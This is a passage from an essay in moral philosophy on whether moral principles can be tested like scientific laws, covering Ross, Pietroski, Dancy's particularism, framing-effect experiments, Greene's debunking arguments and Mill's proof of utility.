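Pietroski is less sure that moral principles are not causal. A cause can occur at the same time as its effect, as when a moving hand moves a pencil. On some theories, one thing causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. Morty would have had no duty to go to the station if he had not made his promise, so on these theories the promise would count as a cause of the duty. Even if moral principles are causal in this sense, it does not follow that an instrument could detect a duty the way a spring balance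 detects a force.

Forces also combine in a way that physicists can calculate. A push of 3 newtons to the north and one of 4 newtons to the east have the same effect as a single push of √(3² + 4²) = 5 newtons in a direction between them. A physicist who knows the total and one of the two pushes can work out the other. Nobody can work out the weight of Morty's promise in this way, because Ross offers no rule for combining duties. Pietroski replies that many sciences are in the same position. Biologists know several causes of evolution, but it is extremely hard to find principles for predicting what will happen when they all act together. This is a good defence of ethics against the charge that it is uniquely imprecise, but we can still learn less about each pro tanto duty from a verdict about someone's overall duty than we can about the forces on a ball from its movement.

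A further objection to Ross's scheme, made in *More Right than Wrong*, is that he never makes sense of how pro tanto duty relates to overall duty. Drawing on Prichard, the paper proposes that we stop treating overall duty as something separate and speak only of what we have most duty to do. Morty would then have some duty to go to the station and more duty to help the child. This keeps Ross's idea that duties have degrees, and a case in which someone ought to break a promise still doesn't refute the claim that we have some duty to keep promises.

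### Laws that hold other things being equal

Pietroski turns Ross's comparison into a theory. On this theory, "Morty has a pro tanto duty to keep his promise" means that he ought to keep it, *other things being equal*. Many scientific laws need the same qualification. Darwin's principle of natural selection implies that a useful trait will become more common in a population. But a gene for a slightly useful trait may lie so close to a gene for a very harmful one that animals usually inherit both, and then the useful trait will become rarer. Biologists do not reject Darwin's principle when this happens, because they can explain what interfered with it.

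The qualification "other things being equal" also removes a paradox. If Morty ought to go to the station and ought to help the child, it seems to follow that he ought to do both. But he can't do both, and if "ought" implies "can", it is false that he ought to do both. Pietroski accepts this reasoning for overall duties and concludes that Morty has only one, to help the child. But the reasoning fails for pro tanto duties. If one person pushes a ball north and another pushes it south, then other things being equal it will move north, and other things being equal it will move south. It does not follow that, other things being equal, it will move both ways.

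Robinson (2008), in *Moral Principles Are Not Moral Laws*, agrees that people ought to keep their promises, other things being equal, but he denies that any such generalisation is a moral principle. Moral principles explain particular duties. For example, he ought to be faithful to his wife because he promised to be, and people ought to keep their promises. Moral principles also imply what would have been true in other circumstances, such as that he would have had to feed his neighbours' cats if he had promised to. And they make the connection between promises and duties more than an accident. A mere generalisation does none of this. If all the coins in his pocket are pennies, that does not explain why any one of them is a penny, or imply that the quarter on his desk would have been a penny if he had put it in his pocket.

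Defenders of moral laws can call these laws a special kind of generalisation, but Robinson thinks they must then explain what makes the laws special. He expects that any good explanation will appeal to something else that has a better claim to be the moral principle. His own candidate is a disposition, like the fragility of a glass. People have the power to put themselves under a duty by promising, and each person has the power to put others under a duty not to kill her. In later work that Frederick discusses, Robinson uses a refrigerator magnet to show how such powers can conflict. Gravity pulls the magnet towards the floor, but the magnet stays on the door because the magnetic force is stronger.

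Frederick replies that Robinson has overlooked William Kneale and Karl Popper's account of natural laws, on which a law is a necessary relationship and not just a regularity. Such a law can explain its instances, and we can use it to infer what would have happened in other circumstances. Frederick adds that we can restate any claim about dispositions as a claim about laws. For example, "salt is disposed to dissolve in water" becomes "necessarily, if salt is in water and other things are equal, it dissolves". Some philosophers think certain laws, such as conservation laws, do not correspond to any disposition. If they are right, laws may be more basic than dispositions.

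Part of this dispute is about the word "law". In his 2008 article Robinson used it for generalisations and regularities, and he allowed that principles might instead be relations between properties, which is fairly close to Frederick's view. The choice between their views also makes little difference to how we could know that promises bind. We can find out whether salt dissolves by putting some in water, but to find out whether people have the power to bind themselves by promising, or whether a necessary relationship connects promises with duties, we would still have to consider particular promises and ask whether they bind.

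Frederick also distinguishes between outweighing a duty and cancelling it, which matters more for testing. Tom has promised to take Geri to a ball and to collect Spike from hospital, but the hospital discharges Spike just as the ball begins. If collecting Spike is more important, it outweighs Tom's duty to Geri without removing it. But if Geri had obtained the promise by fraud or threats, Frederick thinks that would have cancelled the duty, leaving nothing to outweigh.

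Three rules about promises are therefore open to different counterexamples:

| Rule | What would refute it | What would not refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every promise | A promise that someone ought to break | A promise that someone breaks but ought to keep |
| A promise always counts in favour of keeping it | A promise that counts for nothing, or counts against keeping it | A promise that something else outweighs |
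| A promise counts in favour of keeping it unless something cancels it | A promise that counts for nothing although nothing cancels it | A promise that fraud cancels |

### When is such a rule untestable?

Heated metal bars expand, but not in the usual way if someone is hammering on both ends. Since we can't list everything that might interfere, we might say that bars expand by a certain amount "other things being equal". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the worry that this means only that they expand by that amount except when they don't. "Keep your promises, other things being equal" might likewise mean only that we ought to keep our promises except when we ought not to.

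Pietroski's answer is that anyone who asserts such a law is committed to there being an independent factor that explains each exception. In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted. They suggested that an unknown planet was pulling on it, looked where the planet should be, and found Neptune. When Mercury's orbit did not fit the theory, they tried the same explanation and named the supposed planet Vulcan, but nobody found it. Einstein's theory of gravity eventually explained Mercury's orbit without another planet. Newtonians could always have said that something unknown was interfering with Mercury, but this would have been a poor defence without other evidence of it.

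Moral explanations can meet a similar standard. Morty defends missing his appointment on the grounds that a child was injured, and we can check whether a child's injury matters in cases that don't involve promises. He still ought to have helped if he had been out for a walk with nothing else to do. By contrast, suppose someone claims that wearing green is pro tanto wrong, but that something outweighs the wrongness in each of the thousands of cases where people in green seem to be doing nothing wrong. Her rule is untestable if she can't say what that something is, or if it has no importance when people wear blue. But the evidence in Morty's case is another moral judgment, whereas the astronomers could see Neptune through a telescope.

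We can test directly whether a feature has weight by looking for a case in which nothing else favours either option. Suppose Morty has a free afternoon and could visit either of two friends. They would enjoy it equally, and he has promised one of them that he will come. Ross would expect us to judge that Morty should keep the promise. If we judged that Morty may visit either friend, this would suggest that his promise counts for nothing. If we judged that the promise was a reason to visit the other friend, its weight would be the opposite of what Ross expected.

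The test does not work for every choice, because a feature may have some weight even when it fails to tip the balance. Jean-Paul Sartre described a young man who has to choose between fighting for his occupied country and staying with his dying mother. Pietroski thinks that if two duties are so unlike that neither is stronger, either choice is permissible. Suppose the young man has also promised to return a book to someone in the resistance. This promise may well give him some reason to leave his mother without requiring him to.

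Two strong duties can also cancel out. Pietroski imagines that the fates force Aggie to kill one of her twin daughters, and nothing favours one over the other. He thinks either choice is permissible, as it is for someone choosing between two flavours of ice cream. If we looked only at what each person may do, we could not tell that Aggie has two strong duties and the other person has none. Pietroski, like Ross, looks to what is appropriate afterwards. Aggie should feel regret, and Morty owes his friend a message once the child is in the ambulance. These are useful signs of an outweighed duty, but consequentialists can explain some of them too. A message stops the friend from worrying, and people who regret breaking promises are probably more reliable.

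### Do reasons always count the same way?

The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy has argued since the early 1980s that morally relevant features often have no weight, or the opposite of their usual weight. Suppose you borrow a book from a man and then discover that he stole it from the library. Having borrowed a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to him. Dancy thinks that here you have no reason at all to return it to him, not just a weaker reason than you have to take it to the library. A feature can also count the opposite way. People's enjoyment usually counts in favour of an act, but if a crowd would enjoy watching an execution, this seems to make holding it in public worse.

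Dancy argues that reasons for belief also behave this way. If something looks red to you, this is normally a reason to think it is red. But if you know you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the fact that it looks red is a reason to think it is blue. Dancy does not see why moral reasons would be different. He concludes that moral judgement does not depend on principles under which a feature always counts the same way. This view is called particularism, and those who think morality does depend on principles are called generalists.

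One argument for generalism is that we can't explain why an act is right without a principle that covers it. In *Scientific Explanation and Moral Explanation*, Leibowitz (2011) traces this idea to Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim's model of scientific explanation. On this model, we explain why an act is right by deducing its rightness from two premises: the act has a certain feature, and every act with that feature is right. But Hempel and Oppenheim's own first example does not quite fit. When someone puts a thermometer in hot water, the mercury drops at first because the glass expands before the mercury does. This seems to be a good explanation even before anyone states a law of expansion. Leibowitz adds that biologists and historians explain things without exceptionless laws.

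He also argues that centuries of effort have not produced an exceptionless moral principle, so it is worth trying to do without one. This is some evidence against rules such as "every lie is wrong", but weaker evidence against Ross, who did not claim that acts of any one kind are always right overall. The stolen book case counts against Ross if the borrower implicitly promised to return the book to the man who lent it.

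Generalists can reply by describing the morally important feature more carefully. Perhaps it is returning property to its owner, or keeping a promise that did not depend on a deception. Ross had already done this for pleasure, which he thought good only if it is neither undeserved nor the expression of a bad disposition. The crowd's enjoyment of the execution is therefore not a counterexample to his view. But a generalist who adds a condition after every counterexample may never complete the list, and the conditions he has added so far may then not help him judge the next case.

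Principles can also allow for changes in weight without listing every exception. On Pekka Väyrynen's version, as Robinson describes it, a feature counts in a certain way provided that the usual reason for its counting is present. For example, causing pain might be pro tanto wrong when and because it produces something bad in itself. Similarly, returning a loan would count when and because it gives someone back what is his, so you would have no reason to return the book to the thief. A loan that belonged to the lender but that the borrower had no reason to return would be evidence against this principle. But Robinson notes that Väyrynen came to allow that a feature might sometimes fail to count even when its usual reason is present. Unless he can say when this happens, his principle becomes harder to test.

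Mark Lance and Margaret Little, who once called themselves particularists, defend a looser kind of principle. "Fish eggs develop into fish" seems true, although many fish eggs do not. Lance and Little think that "lying is wrong" similarly describes how lying counts in certain privileged conditions. But as Robinson presents their view, which conditions are privileged depends on our purposes as theorists. Someone determined to keep a rule could then dismiss every counterexample as arising in unprivileged conditions.

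So particularists are probably right that many familiar rules have cases in which the usual reason disappears, but some principles may have no such cases. For example, it is hard to think of a situation in which the fact that an act would cause an innocent child agony wouldn't count against it. It is also hard to tell a reason with no weight from one with very little. Most people would say that the borrower owes the thief no apology for taking the book to the library, whereas Morty does owe his friend one. This supports Dancy's verdict about the book, but a generalist could answer that the duty to the thief is too slight to call for an apology. Particularists and generalists both need judgments about how much a consideration counts, and these are usually less certain than judgments about what someone should do.

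## Are judgements about cases reliable evidence?

A philosopher who rejects a rule because of what it implies about a case assumes that her own judgement about the case has some connection with the truth. Harman (1977), in *Ethics and observation*, gave an influential reason to doubt this. He agreed that we can test moral rules against our judgements about cases. If a doctor can save either one badly injured accident victim or five others, she seems right to save the five, which supports the rule that we should always choose five lives over one. But it seems wrong for a surgeon to kill a healthy patient and use his organs to save five others, which counts against the same rule. These tests compare a rule with our feelings about imagined cases, and Harman asked whether moral rules can also be tested against the world.

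He compared two people who each make a judgement without stopping to reason. A physicist sees a trail of vapour in a cloud chamber, a device for detecting particles, and thinks, "There goes a proton." Someone else turns a corner, sees children setting fire to a cat, and thinks that they are doing something wrong. Both judgements depend on what the person already believes, since nobody could recognise a proton's trail without knowing some physics. But the best explanation of the physicist's thought includes the proton, which caused the trail. If his training and expectations explained the thought equally well without a proton, the thought would not be evidence of one. To explain the other person's thought, we need to mention the children, the burning cat and her moral upbringing, but we do not seem to need the further fact that burning the cat is wrong.

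Harman also considered whether moral principles are more like those of mathematics, since nobody perceives the number 12 either. He thought that observation supports mathematics indirectly, because scientists use it to explain what they observe. But they never seem to need the principle that people ought to keep promises for such explanations. This is a further difficulty for Ross's comparison between duties and axioms.

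Nicholas Sturgeon, another American philosopher, objected that Harman's contrast takes scepticism about morality for granted. Cline (2015) sets out Sturgeon's reply in *Moral Explanations, Thick and Thin*. Sturgeon tests whether a fact is relevant to an explanation by asking whether the same thing would have happened without it. If what the children did had not been wrong, they would have had to do something else, such as washing the cat, because acts cannot differ morally without differing in some other way. The onlooker would then not have thought their act wrong. So her judgement depends on the wrongness, provided her moral views are roughly true. The physicist's judgement needs a similar proviso, because if his theory of particles is mistaken, no proton explains what he saw.

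Sturgeon and his allies also point to everyday explanations that seem to mention moral facts. For example, racial oppression caused protests in South Africa under apartheid, and Hitler had millions of people killed because he was morally depraved. Critics answer that people's belief that they were oppressed explains the protests better, though presumably they believed it because it was true. Cline objects that a word like "oppressive" may describe how a government behaves without evaluation being part of its meaning. If so, the most convincing of these explanations do not require moral facts, and Sturgeon would have to rely on less plausible ones that use words like "wrong".

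Sturgeon has a good answer to the charge that moral facts could not make any difference to what people believe, but his test does not show whose moral beliefs are true. A follower of Ross condemns the man who breaks his promise to A to do slightly more good for B. She can say that if the act had not been wrong, he would not have been breaking a promise, and she would not have condemned it. A consequentialist approves, and can say that if the act had not been right, it would have done less good, and she would not have approved. Each verdict passes the test if we assume the judge's own theory, but at least one is mistaken. An intuitionist may not mind, because she never claimed that wrongness acts on our senses, but she still needs a reason to think her verdicts are usually true.

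### Can a moral conviction refute a scientific finding?

If verdicts about cases worked like observations, we could sometimes use them as evidence against a scientific claim. Barber (2013), in *Science's Immunity to Moral Refutation*, argues that we never can. Suppose marine biologists report that our eating fish causes them great pain. Most people believe that eating fish is permissible, that causing unnecessary pain is wrong, and that we could live happily without fish. These beliefs and the biologists' report cannot all be true. The biologists' evidence may well change someone's mind about eating fish, but it would be absurd for her to cite the permissibility of eating fish as evidence that they have misread their data. Barber does not think this is just because moral evidence is weak. If the data supported two theories in physics equally, a moral conviction that fitted only one of them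 would not give us even a slight reason to prefer it.

There are apparent exceptions. A historian who learns that an ancient regime was oppressive may infer that it did not last long. But she could draw the same conclusion from how the regime treated people and how they probably reacted, without taking a moral view.

Sceptics can easily explain why moral convictions do not refute scientific findings, since they deny that such convictions are good evidence of anything. Barber uses an example to offer an explanation that believers in moral knowledge could accept. You are about to go into town for a pizza when you dimly remember hearing that the pizzeria has closed. You cannot treat your belief that the trip is sensible as evidence that it is still open, because the trip is sensible only if the pizzeria is open. Similarly, people's belief that they may eat fish depends on the assumption that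 this does not cause great pain.

Barber infers that principles such as "breaking promises is wrong" have a priori support, while judgements about what someone should do in a particular situation get their support only from these principles and from ordinary facts. If judgements about particular situations also had support of their own, we could use them against the biologists. Believers in moral knowledge must therefore reason from principles to cases and not the other way round, which rules out the usual understanding of reflective equilibrium. Barber allows that thinking about cases may help a person discover which principles she already accepts.

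A defender of the method of cases can reply that a verdict about an imagined case is a conditional, such as that if a surgeon could save five patients only by killing one, she ought not to do it. Evidence for this conditional could count against a moral rule, but it could never conflict with a medical finding, because it is not evidence about what surgeons can do. Barber answers a similar reply by arguing that we use the same mental abilities for real and imagined cases, so verdicts about both must have independent support if either does. But a verdict about a real case may combine such a conditional with a belief about the facts, and science could refute only the factual belief. So his argument seems stronger against philosophers who think we literally perceive wrongness than against those who think we can judge a fully described case a priori.

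### Order and wording

Psychologists can test whether people change their moral verdicts when something irrelevant changes, even though they cannot check those verdicts against the moral facts. If someone says that an act is wrong under one description and permissible under an equivalent one, at least one of her verdicts is mistaken, even if nobody knows which.

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) presented moral cases in different orders to professional philosophers and two comparison groups. The order affected all three groups' verdicts by similar amounts. In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), they looked for conditions in which philosophers would do better. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone judged a version of the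 bystander's switch and a case in which someone stops the runaway vehicle by either pushing a man in front of it or dropping him through a trapdoor. Participants rated the cases from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

| Act | Mean rating when judged first | Mean rating when judged second |
|---|---|---|
| Throwing the switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Dropping the man | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Pushing the man | 5.5 | 5.2 |

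When people judged the switch first, 24% rated it the same as the push, compared with 45% when they judged the push first. The experimenters told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait fifteen seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long, but the order affected them just as much. The order also affected philosophers as much as everyone else, including those who specialised in ethics, considered themselves experts on these cases or said they already had stable opinions about them.

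These figures give a minimum for the error rate that matters in deciding whether to trust an apparent counterexample. At least 21% of people would change their answer about whether the two acts are equally bad if they saw the cases in the other order. Each of them would be wrong in at least one order, so the error rate averaged over the two orders is at least about 10%. It may be much higher, because people can also be wrong in both orders.

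But the order affected some verdicts more than others. The verdict that pushing is wrong, on which deontologists rely, hardly changed. The verdict about the switch, which Thomson gave up in 2008, crossed the midpoint. So the experiments cast more doubt on rules that philosophers designed to permit the switch than on the judgement that pushing is wrong.

The order of the cases may also influence which principles people accept. In the 2012 experiment, 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect after seeing the cases in one order, compared with 46% after seeing them in the other. In 2015 there was no clear difference, with figures of 59% and 62%.

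The 2015 participants also considered a disease that would kill 800 people. One programme would save 200 of them. Another had a one in four chance of saving all 800 and a three in four chance of saving nobody. Some participants read how many people would be saved and others read how many would die. They also considered a similar case about a nuclear accident. Counting only whichever of the two cases each person saw first, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble in the "saved" version and 79% in the "die" version. The figures for non-philosophers were 43% and 83%.

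People may have read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", which could make their choices reasonable. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt this, partly because the wording should then have influenced the second case just as much, but its effect there was weaker. Another reply is that both programmes may be permissible, in which case someone who prefers different ones on different occasions need not have made a moral mistake. If this is a mistake, it concerns how to weigh lives against risk, so consequentialists should worry about it too.

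*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, on whether moral judgements change when a description emphasises good rather than bad outcomes. When different people read each version, the two groups' answers differed by half a standard deviation on average (*d* = 0.50). Journals are more likely to publish positive results, and correcting for this reduced the estimate to 0.22. On a question that divides people evenly, an effect of that size corresponds to roughly 55% giving a certain answer under one wording and 45% under the other.

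Other irrelevant factors have effects of similar size. *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) combined studies of 9,672 people and found that reading a dilemma in a foreign language makes people slightly more utilitarian. The effect was 0.23 on a nearly identical scale, and it was largest in dilemmas about harming someone directly. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* describes research by Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann, who tested ethicists for five common biases. Some of the biases affected the ethicists too, though sometimes slightly less than they affected laypeople.

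Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, argues that an irrelevant influence makes a verdict unreliable only if it is likely enough to change that verdict. She discusses an experiment in which Nick sells Kathy a car and lies to her about a defect. When participants first read that Nick and Kathy were strangers, and later that they were friends, 88% judged the lie to a friend worse. In the reverse order, 66% did. Demaree-Cotton concludes that the order had a 22% chance of determining a given person's answer. Across the studies she examined, about 80% of verdicts would have stayed the same under a different framing. She was replying to Sinnott-Armstrong, who thought that a 45% probability of error was enough to make a belief unjustified.

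McDonald and colleagues object that a difference between two groups does not show how many individuals would change their minds, because people who move in opposite directions cancel out. In the car example, between 22% and 46% of people might change their answer. Researchers can find out more by showing both versions to the same people, as Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) did for four types of framing effect in *Moral framing effects within subjects*. They concluded that the case against some moral judgements had become stronger. But a person who changes her answer may be right half the time, so even if 46% of people changed theirs, this alone would imply an average error rate of only 23%.

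Andow points out in *Reliable but not home free?* that framing may also change how strong an intuition is without changing anyone's verdict. This is a problem for philosophers who decide between a rule and a verdict by asking which they are more confident of, as Shaver did in his reply to Thomson.

Demaree-Cotton is probably right about clear cases. Nothing in these experiments suggests that rewording a case would make many people approve of burning cats. The effects are more worrying in cases where people already disagree, and philosophers often need those cases to decide between rival rules.

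### Greene's experiments and the case against deontology

A verdict that never changes may still be unjustified if its cause has no connection with its truth. Debunking arguments are meant to show that verdicts are unjustified for this reason. The best-known one against deontology draws on the work of Joshua Greene, an American psychologist and philosopher. In 2001 he and his colleagues scanned the brains of two groups of nine people while they thought about sixty dilemmas. Dilemmas like the footbridge, where someone harms another person directly, produced more activity in areas associated with emotion, while dilemmas like the switch produced more in areas associated with working memory. Greene developed a dual-process theory, according to which quick emotional reactions tend to produce deontological verdicts and slower, controlled reasoning tends to produce consequentialist ones.

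Killoren (2010), in *Moral Intuitions, Reliability and Disagreement*, examines how the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer used this research. Singer suggested that Greene might have "not only explained, but explained away" the puzzle of why we may throw the switch but not push the man. If pushing seems worse only because killing someone up close upsets us more, there may be no moral principle behind the difference.

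Killoren replies that an emotion can be evidence that an act is wrong without making it wrong, just as a thermometer can show that a room is warm without making it warm. He also considers the argument that emotions are misleading because people feel disgust at the sight of open-heart surgery, which is not wrong. But this disgust does not make them think the surgeon is doing wrong, so it must differ in some way from the emotion they feel about pushing the man. Emotions of the second kind might still be good evidence.

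Selim Berker, in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009), argued that the brain scans do no real work in the case against deontology. The best version of the argument, he thought, is roughly this:

1. Deontological verdicts respond to whether someone causes harm in an up-close and personal way.
2. Whether harm is up close and personal does not matter morally.
3. So deontological verdicts respond to something that does not matter morally, and we should not trust them.

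A brain scan cannot support step 2, which is itself a moral intuition. We can test step 1 without brain scans by varying the cases and seeing how people's verdicts change. Regina Rini raises a related problem. Someone who dismisses a verdict because of its psychological cause must judge that this cause is morally irrelevant. But that judgement has a psychological cause too, and a critic could ask for a further judgement about whether that cause is a good one, and so on.

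Berker's objection seems correct, but consequentialists can still use experiments about behaviour, because many deontologists accept step 2. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2015 experiment, participants rated pushing the man worst, at 5.3 on average, followed by dropping him through a trapdoor at 4.5 and throwing the switch at 3.7. Physical contact therefore seems to explain about half the gap between the push and the switch. Kamm thought that toppling a man with a button was as wrong as pushing him by hand, but these participants apparently found a similar act, dropping him through a trapdoor, less bad than pushing him. The other half of the gap remains when nobody touches the man, so physical contact does not fully explain the deontological verdict. It cannot explain Ross's verdict about promises either, since people can break promises without touching anyone.

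The evidence for Greene's theory is weaker than it once seemed. His 2001 paper reported that people took longer to approve of harming someone directly than to condemn it. In 2009 Jonathan McGuire and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that this difference came from a few dilemmas in which almost nobody approved. Greene's group had also found that a distracting task slowed consequentialist verdicts but not deontological ones. But Rehren (2024) combined the published experiments of this general kind in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, and found an average effect that was in the direction Greene's theory predicts but was not statistically significant. Bence Bago and Wim De Neys (2019) asked people for an immediate answer and then let them think again. Most of those who finally gave a consequentialist answer had already given it the first time.

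Stephen Butterfill's lecture slides for 2025–26, *Conclusion*, give a version of the argument that does not assume that emotions are misleading or that closeness is irrelevant. Butterfill argues that we have faster and slower ways of making moral judgements, and that the faster ones are unreliable in unfamiliar situations. Philosophers, he says, use the faster ways when they rely on verdicts they have not inferred from anything, and the situations they discuss are unfamiliar. He concludes that these verdicts cannot serve as premises in an argument that aims at knowledge. This is a good reason to be cautious about trolleys on looped tracks, but people have plenty of experience of promises. Butterfill applies the same conclusion to debatable principles that philosophers accept without inference, so consequentialists who find their own principle self-evident are no better off.

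### Evolution

Evolution provides a broader debunking argument, which Huemer explains in *Revisionary Intuitionism* (2008) by comparing moral beliefs with beliefs about predators. An animal that wants to avoid predators does better if it knows where they are, so natural selection favours accurate beliefs about them. But moral beliefs influence what people want, so selection would favour whichever ones led our ancestors to have more surviving descendants, whether or not they were true. This easily explains why people think they owe more to their own children than to strangers. Sharon Street argued in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) that reflection cannot solve the problem, because we can assess our value judgements only by relying on other value judgements with the same origin.

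Singer thinks this argument damages deontology more than utilitarianism, because selection would not have favoured equal concern for strangers. He may be right about equal concern, but utilitarians also need to know what is good for people, and selection easily explains why we think pain is bad. If an evolutionary explanation is enough to discredit a belief, utilitarians cannot rely on that one either.

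### Learning rules from examples

Shaun Nichols and colleagues explain deontological judgements differently, proposing that people learn moral rules by sensible statistical reasoning. Suppose a child wants to know whether a rule forbids only dropping litter or also forbids leaving other people's litter on the ground. Under the broader rule, she would expect adults to scold people for both, with, say, 40% of the scoldings being for dropping litter. The probability that three scoldings would all be for dropping litter is then 0.4³, or 0.064, under the broader rule, and 1 under the narrower rule. Three such scoldings therefore favour the narrower rule by about 16 to 1.

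In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016), Nichols and colleagues gave people examples of violations of unfamiliar rules and asked what else the rules forbade. Participants tended to infer that a rule forbade causing an outcome but not allowing it when the examples only showed people causing it, and to infer a broader rule when the examples included people who had allowed it. A single example of someone intentionally causing the outcome was enough for them to infer the narrower rule, which might suggest an innate bias. But Alisabeth Ayars and Nichols (2017) found that people who had just learned three rules against allowing something were more likely to think the next rule was of that kind too. So people may expect rules to forbid causing an outcome but not allowing it because most of the rules they have learned are like that.

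If this is right, people who distinguish between doing harm and allowing it may have drawn a reasonable conclusion from what they were taught, rather than following a blind emotional reaction. But their evidence supports only a conclusion about which rules their community accepts. A child in a slave-owning society could reason the same way and conclude, correctly, that her community forbids helping a slave escape. The experiments help to explain why people accept deontological rules, but to justify those rules we would also need some reason to think that the people who taught them these rules were right.

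### Keeping the less distorted intuitions

Huemer thinks we should use the evidence of bias to decide which intuitions to trust, instead of giving them all up. We should distrust an intuition if it is peculiar to our own culture, if it would have helped our ancestors to reproduce, or if it favours ourselves. For example, many Americans feel that polygamy is obviously wrong, but Huemer cites a survey that lists 1,045 societies with at least occasional polygamy and only 186 that were exclusively monogamous. This gives us a reason not to rely on the intuition, though it does not show that polygamy is permissible.

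Huemer also recommends looking for a large set of intuitions that fit together. In reply to Street, he imagines a detective who separately interviews six witnesses to a robbery. Two report the same number plate, and the others report four different ones. Most of the witnesses are wrong, but the detective should believe the two who agree. If the witnesses were guessing, the chance that two of them would pick the same wrong number is about one in 145 million. Intuitions that agree might also be trustworthy, even if most intuitions are false. But a shared culture and evolutionary history could lead people to the same false intuitions, just as a rumour could lead witnesses to the same false report.

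Huemer thinks that this method would lead us to reject most of traditional sexual morality, and perhaps deontology. He is especially suspicious of principles at the level of Ross's duties, because they are specific enough for emotion and culture to distort them and general enough to have exceptions that nobody has noticed. He gives more weight to "formal" intuitions, which are not about whether any particular kind of thing is good or bad. One example is that if doing one thing is wrong and doing another is wrong, then doing both is wrong.

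He uses this principle to construct a problem for deontologists. Suppose that someone can perform either, both or neither of two acts, which affect two people's welfare as follows:

| What is done | Effect on the first person | Effect on the second person |
|---|---|---|
| First act only | −1 | +2 |
| Second act only | +2 | −1 |
| Both acts | +1 | +1 |

Even a moderate deontologist may think each act is wrong, because it harms one person to give the other a slightly greater benefit. The formal principle then implies that performing both acts is wrong, although doing so would make both people better off.

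Huemer does not claim that this refutes deontology, and there is a fairly good reply. Suppose two drugs would each poison a patient if taken alone but would cure him if taken together. It is wrong to give him either drug alone but right to give him both. The formal principle therefore needs to be stated more carefully, and Huemer also offers a version on which doing both is wrong if the first act is wrong and the second is wrong *given that one does the first*. A deontologist can accept this version but deny that the second act is wrong once someone has performed the first, because the second act makes up for the harm to the first person and still leaves the second person better off than he was at the start.

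Huemer's tests give a mixed result for the duty to keep promises. Keeping a promise often disadvantages the person who made it, and many cultures recognise the duty, so neither self-interest nor local custom seems enough to explain why people believe in it. But people who keep their word are more likely to get help from others, so natural selection could well have favoured the belief.

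## What can evidence about desires show?

Nobody can check a moral verdict against the moral facts, but it is fairly easy to find out what people want. They say what they want, and they choose it and pay for it when they can. Mill thought that this was the right kind of evidence for the first principle of ethics. In the fourth chapter of *Utilitarianism*, Mill argued roughly as follows:

1. The only proof that an object is visible is that people see it. Similarly, the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it.
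2. Each person desires her own happiness.
3. So each person's happiness is a good to her, and the general happiness is a good to all people taken together.
4. People desire nothing for its own sake except happiness and things that have become part of their happiness.
5. So happiness is the only thing desirable as an end, and promoting it is the test of all conduct, including moral conduct.

Step 4 looks false, because some people want to be honest even when honesty makes them no happier. Mill replied by comparing virtue with money. Money is valuable in itself only for what it can buy, yet some people come to want it more than any of those things, and having it becomes part of their happiness. A person who loves honesty for itself is likewise pleased to be honest and pained when she falls short. Mill said that step 4 was a question of fact, which people could settle by observing themselves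 and others. But he also thought that "desiring a thing" and "finding it pleasant" name the same psychological fact. If so, it is hard to imagine an observation that would count against step 4. Sayre-McCord (2001) defends much of the argument in *Mill's “Proof” of the Principle of Utility*, but he cannot see why Mill expected the evidence to support step 4.

Mill allowed that someone of settled character may keep her word out of habit, without any thought of pleasure. He thought that such habits grow out of earlier desires and give us no reason to think their objects are good in themselves. So if she went on keeping her word long after it had stopped pleasing her, Mill would not have counted this as evidence for the duty to keep promises that Ross defended.

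Moore attacked step 1 in *Hedonism*, the third chapter of *Principia Ethica*. "Visible" means "able to be seen", but "desirable" means "worth desiring" rather than "able to be desired", just as "detestable" describes what people ought to detest. The fact that people desire something proves that they can desire it, but they can also desire bad things. Mill wrote of better and nobler objects of desire, so he could hardly think that wanting something makes it worth wanting.

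Sidgwick objected to step 3. If each person desires a different part of the general happiness, it does not follow that anyone desires the whole, and Sidgwick thought that a group cannot have a desire that none of its members has. For example, when two chess players each want to win, nobody wants them both to win. Sidgwick filled the gap with his axiom of benevolence, which is an intuition and not a fact about desires.

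Seth (1908) questioned whether Mill was attempting the inference that Sidgwick criticised. In a letter of 1868, Mill explained that he meant only that if A's happiness is a good, and B's and C's are too, their sum must be a good. This claim is more modest, but it still gives A no reason to care about B's happiness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill’s Moral and Political Philosophy* suggests that Mill was assuming that morality, unlike prudence, is impartial. Prudence aims at a person's own happiness, so an impartial morality would aim at everyone's. This reading makes the proof more respectable, but it relies on a premise about impartiality that no fact about desires supports.

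### Desire as an appearance of value

Sayre-McCord has a more charitable reading of step 1, on which Mill was comparing desire with sight. If a tomato looks red to someone, she has evidence that it is red, though she should think again if she learns that a red lamp is shining on it. Orsi, in *Mill's Proof and the Guise of the Good*, sets out the corresponding argument about desire:

1. If someone desires a thing, it appears desirable to her.
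2. The way things appear is normally evidence of how they are, though other evidence can defeat it.
3. So if someone desires a thing, she has some evidence that it is desirable.

Bad desires are no longer an objection, because they are like optical illusions. Sayre-McCord also answers Sidgwick, by taking Mill to assume that when a woman desires her own happiness, the happiness appears good to her, and its being hers is no part of what makes it appear good. She must then admit that something good has happened whenever anyone is happy. An egoist will reply that her happiness appears good to her because it is hers, and Sayre-McCord grants that it would be hard to settle whether people have such desires.

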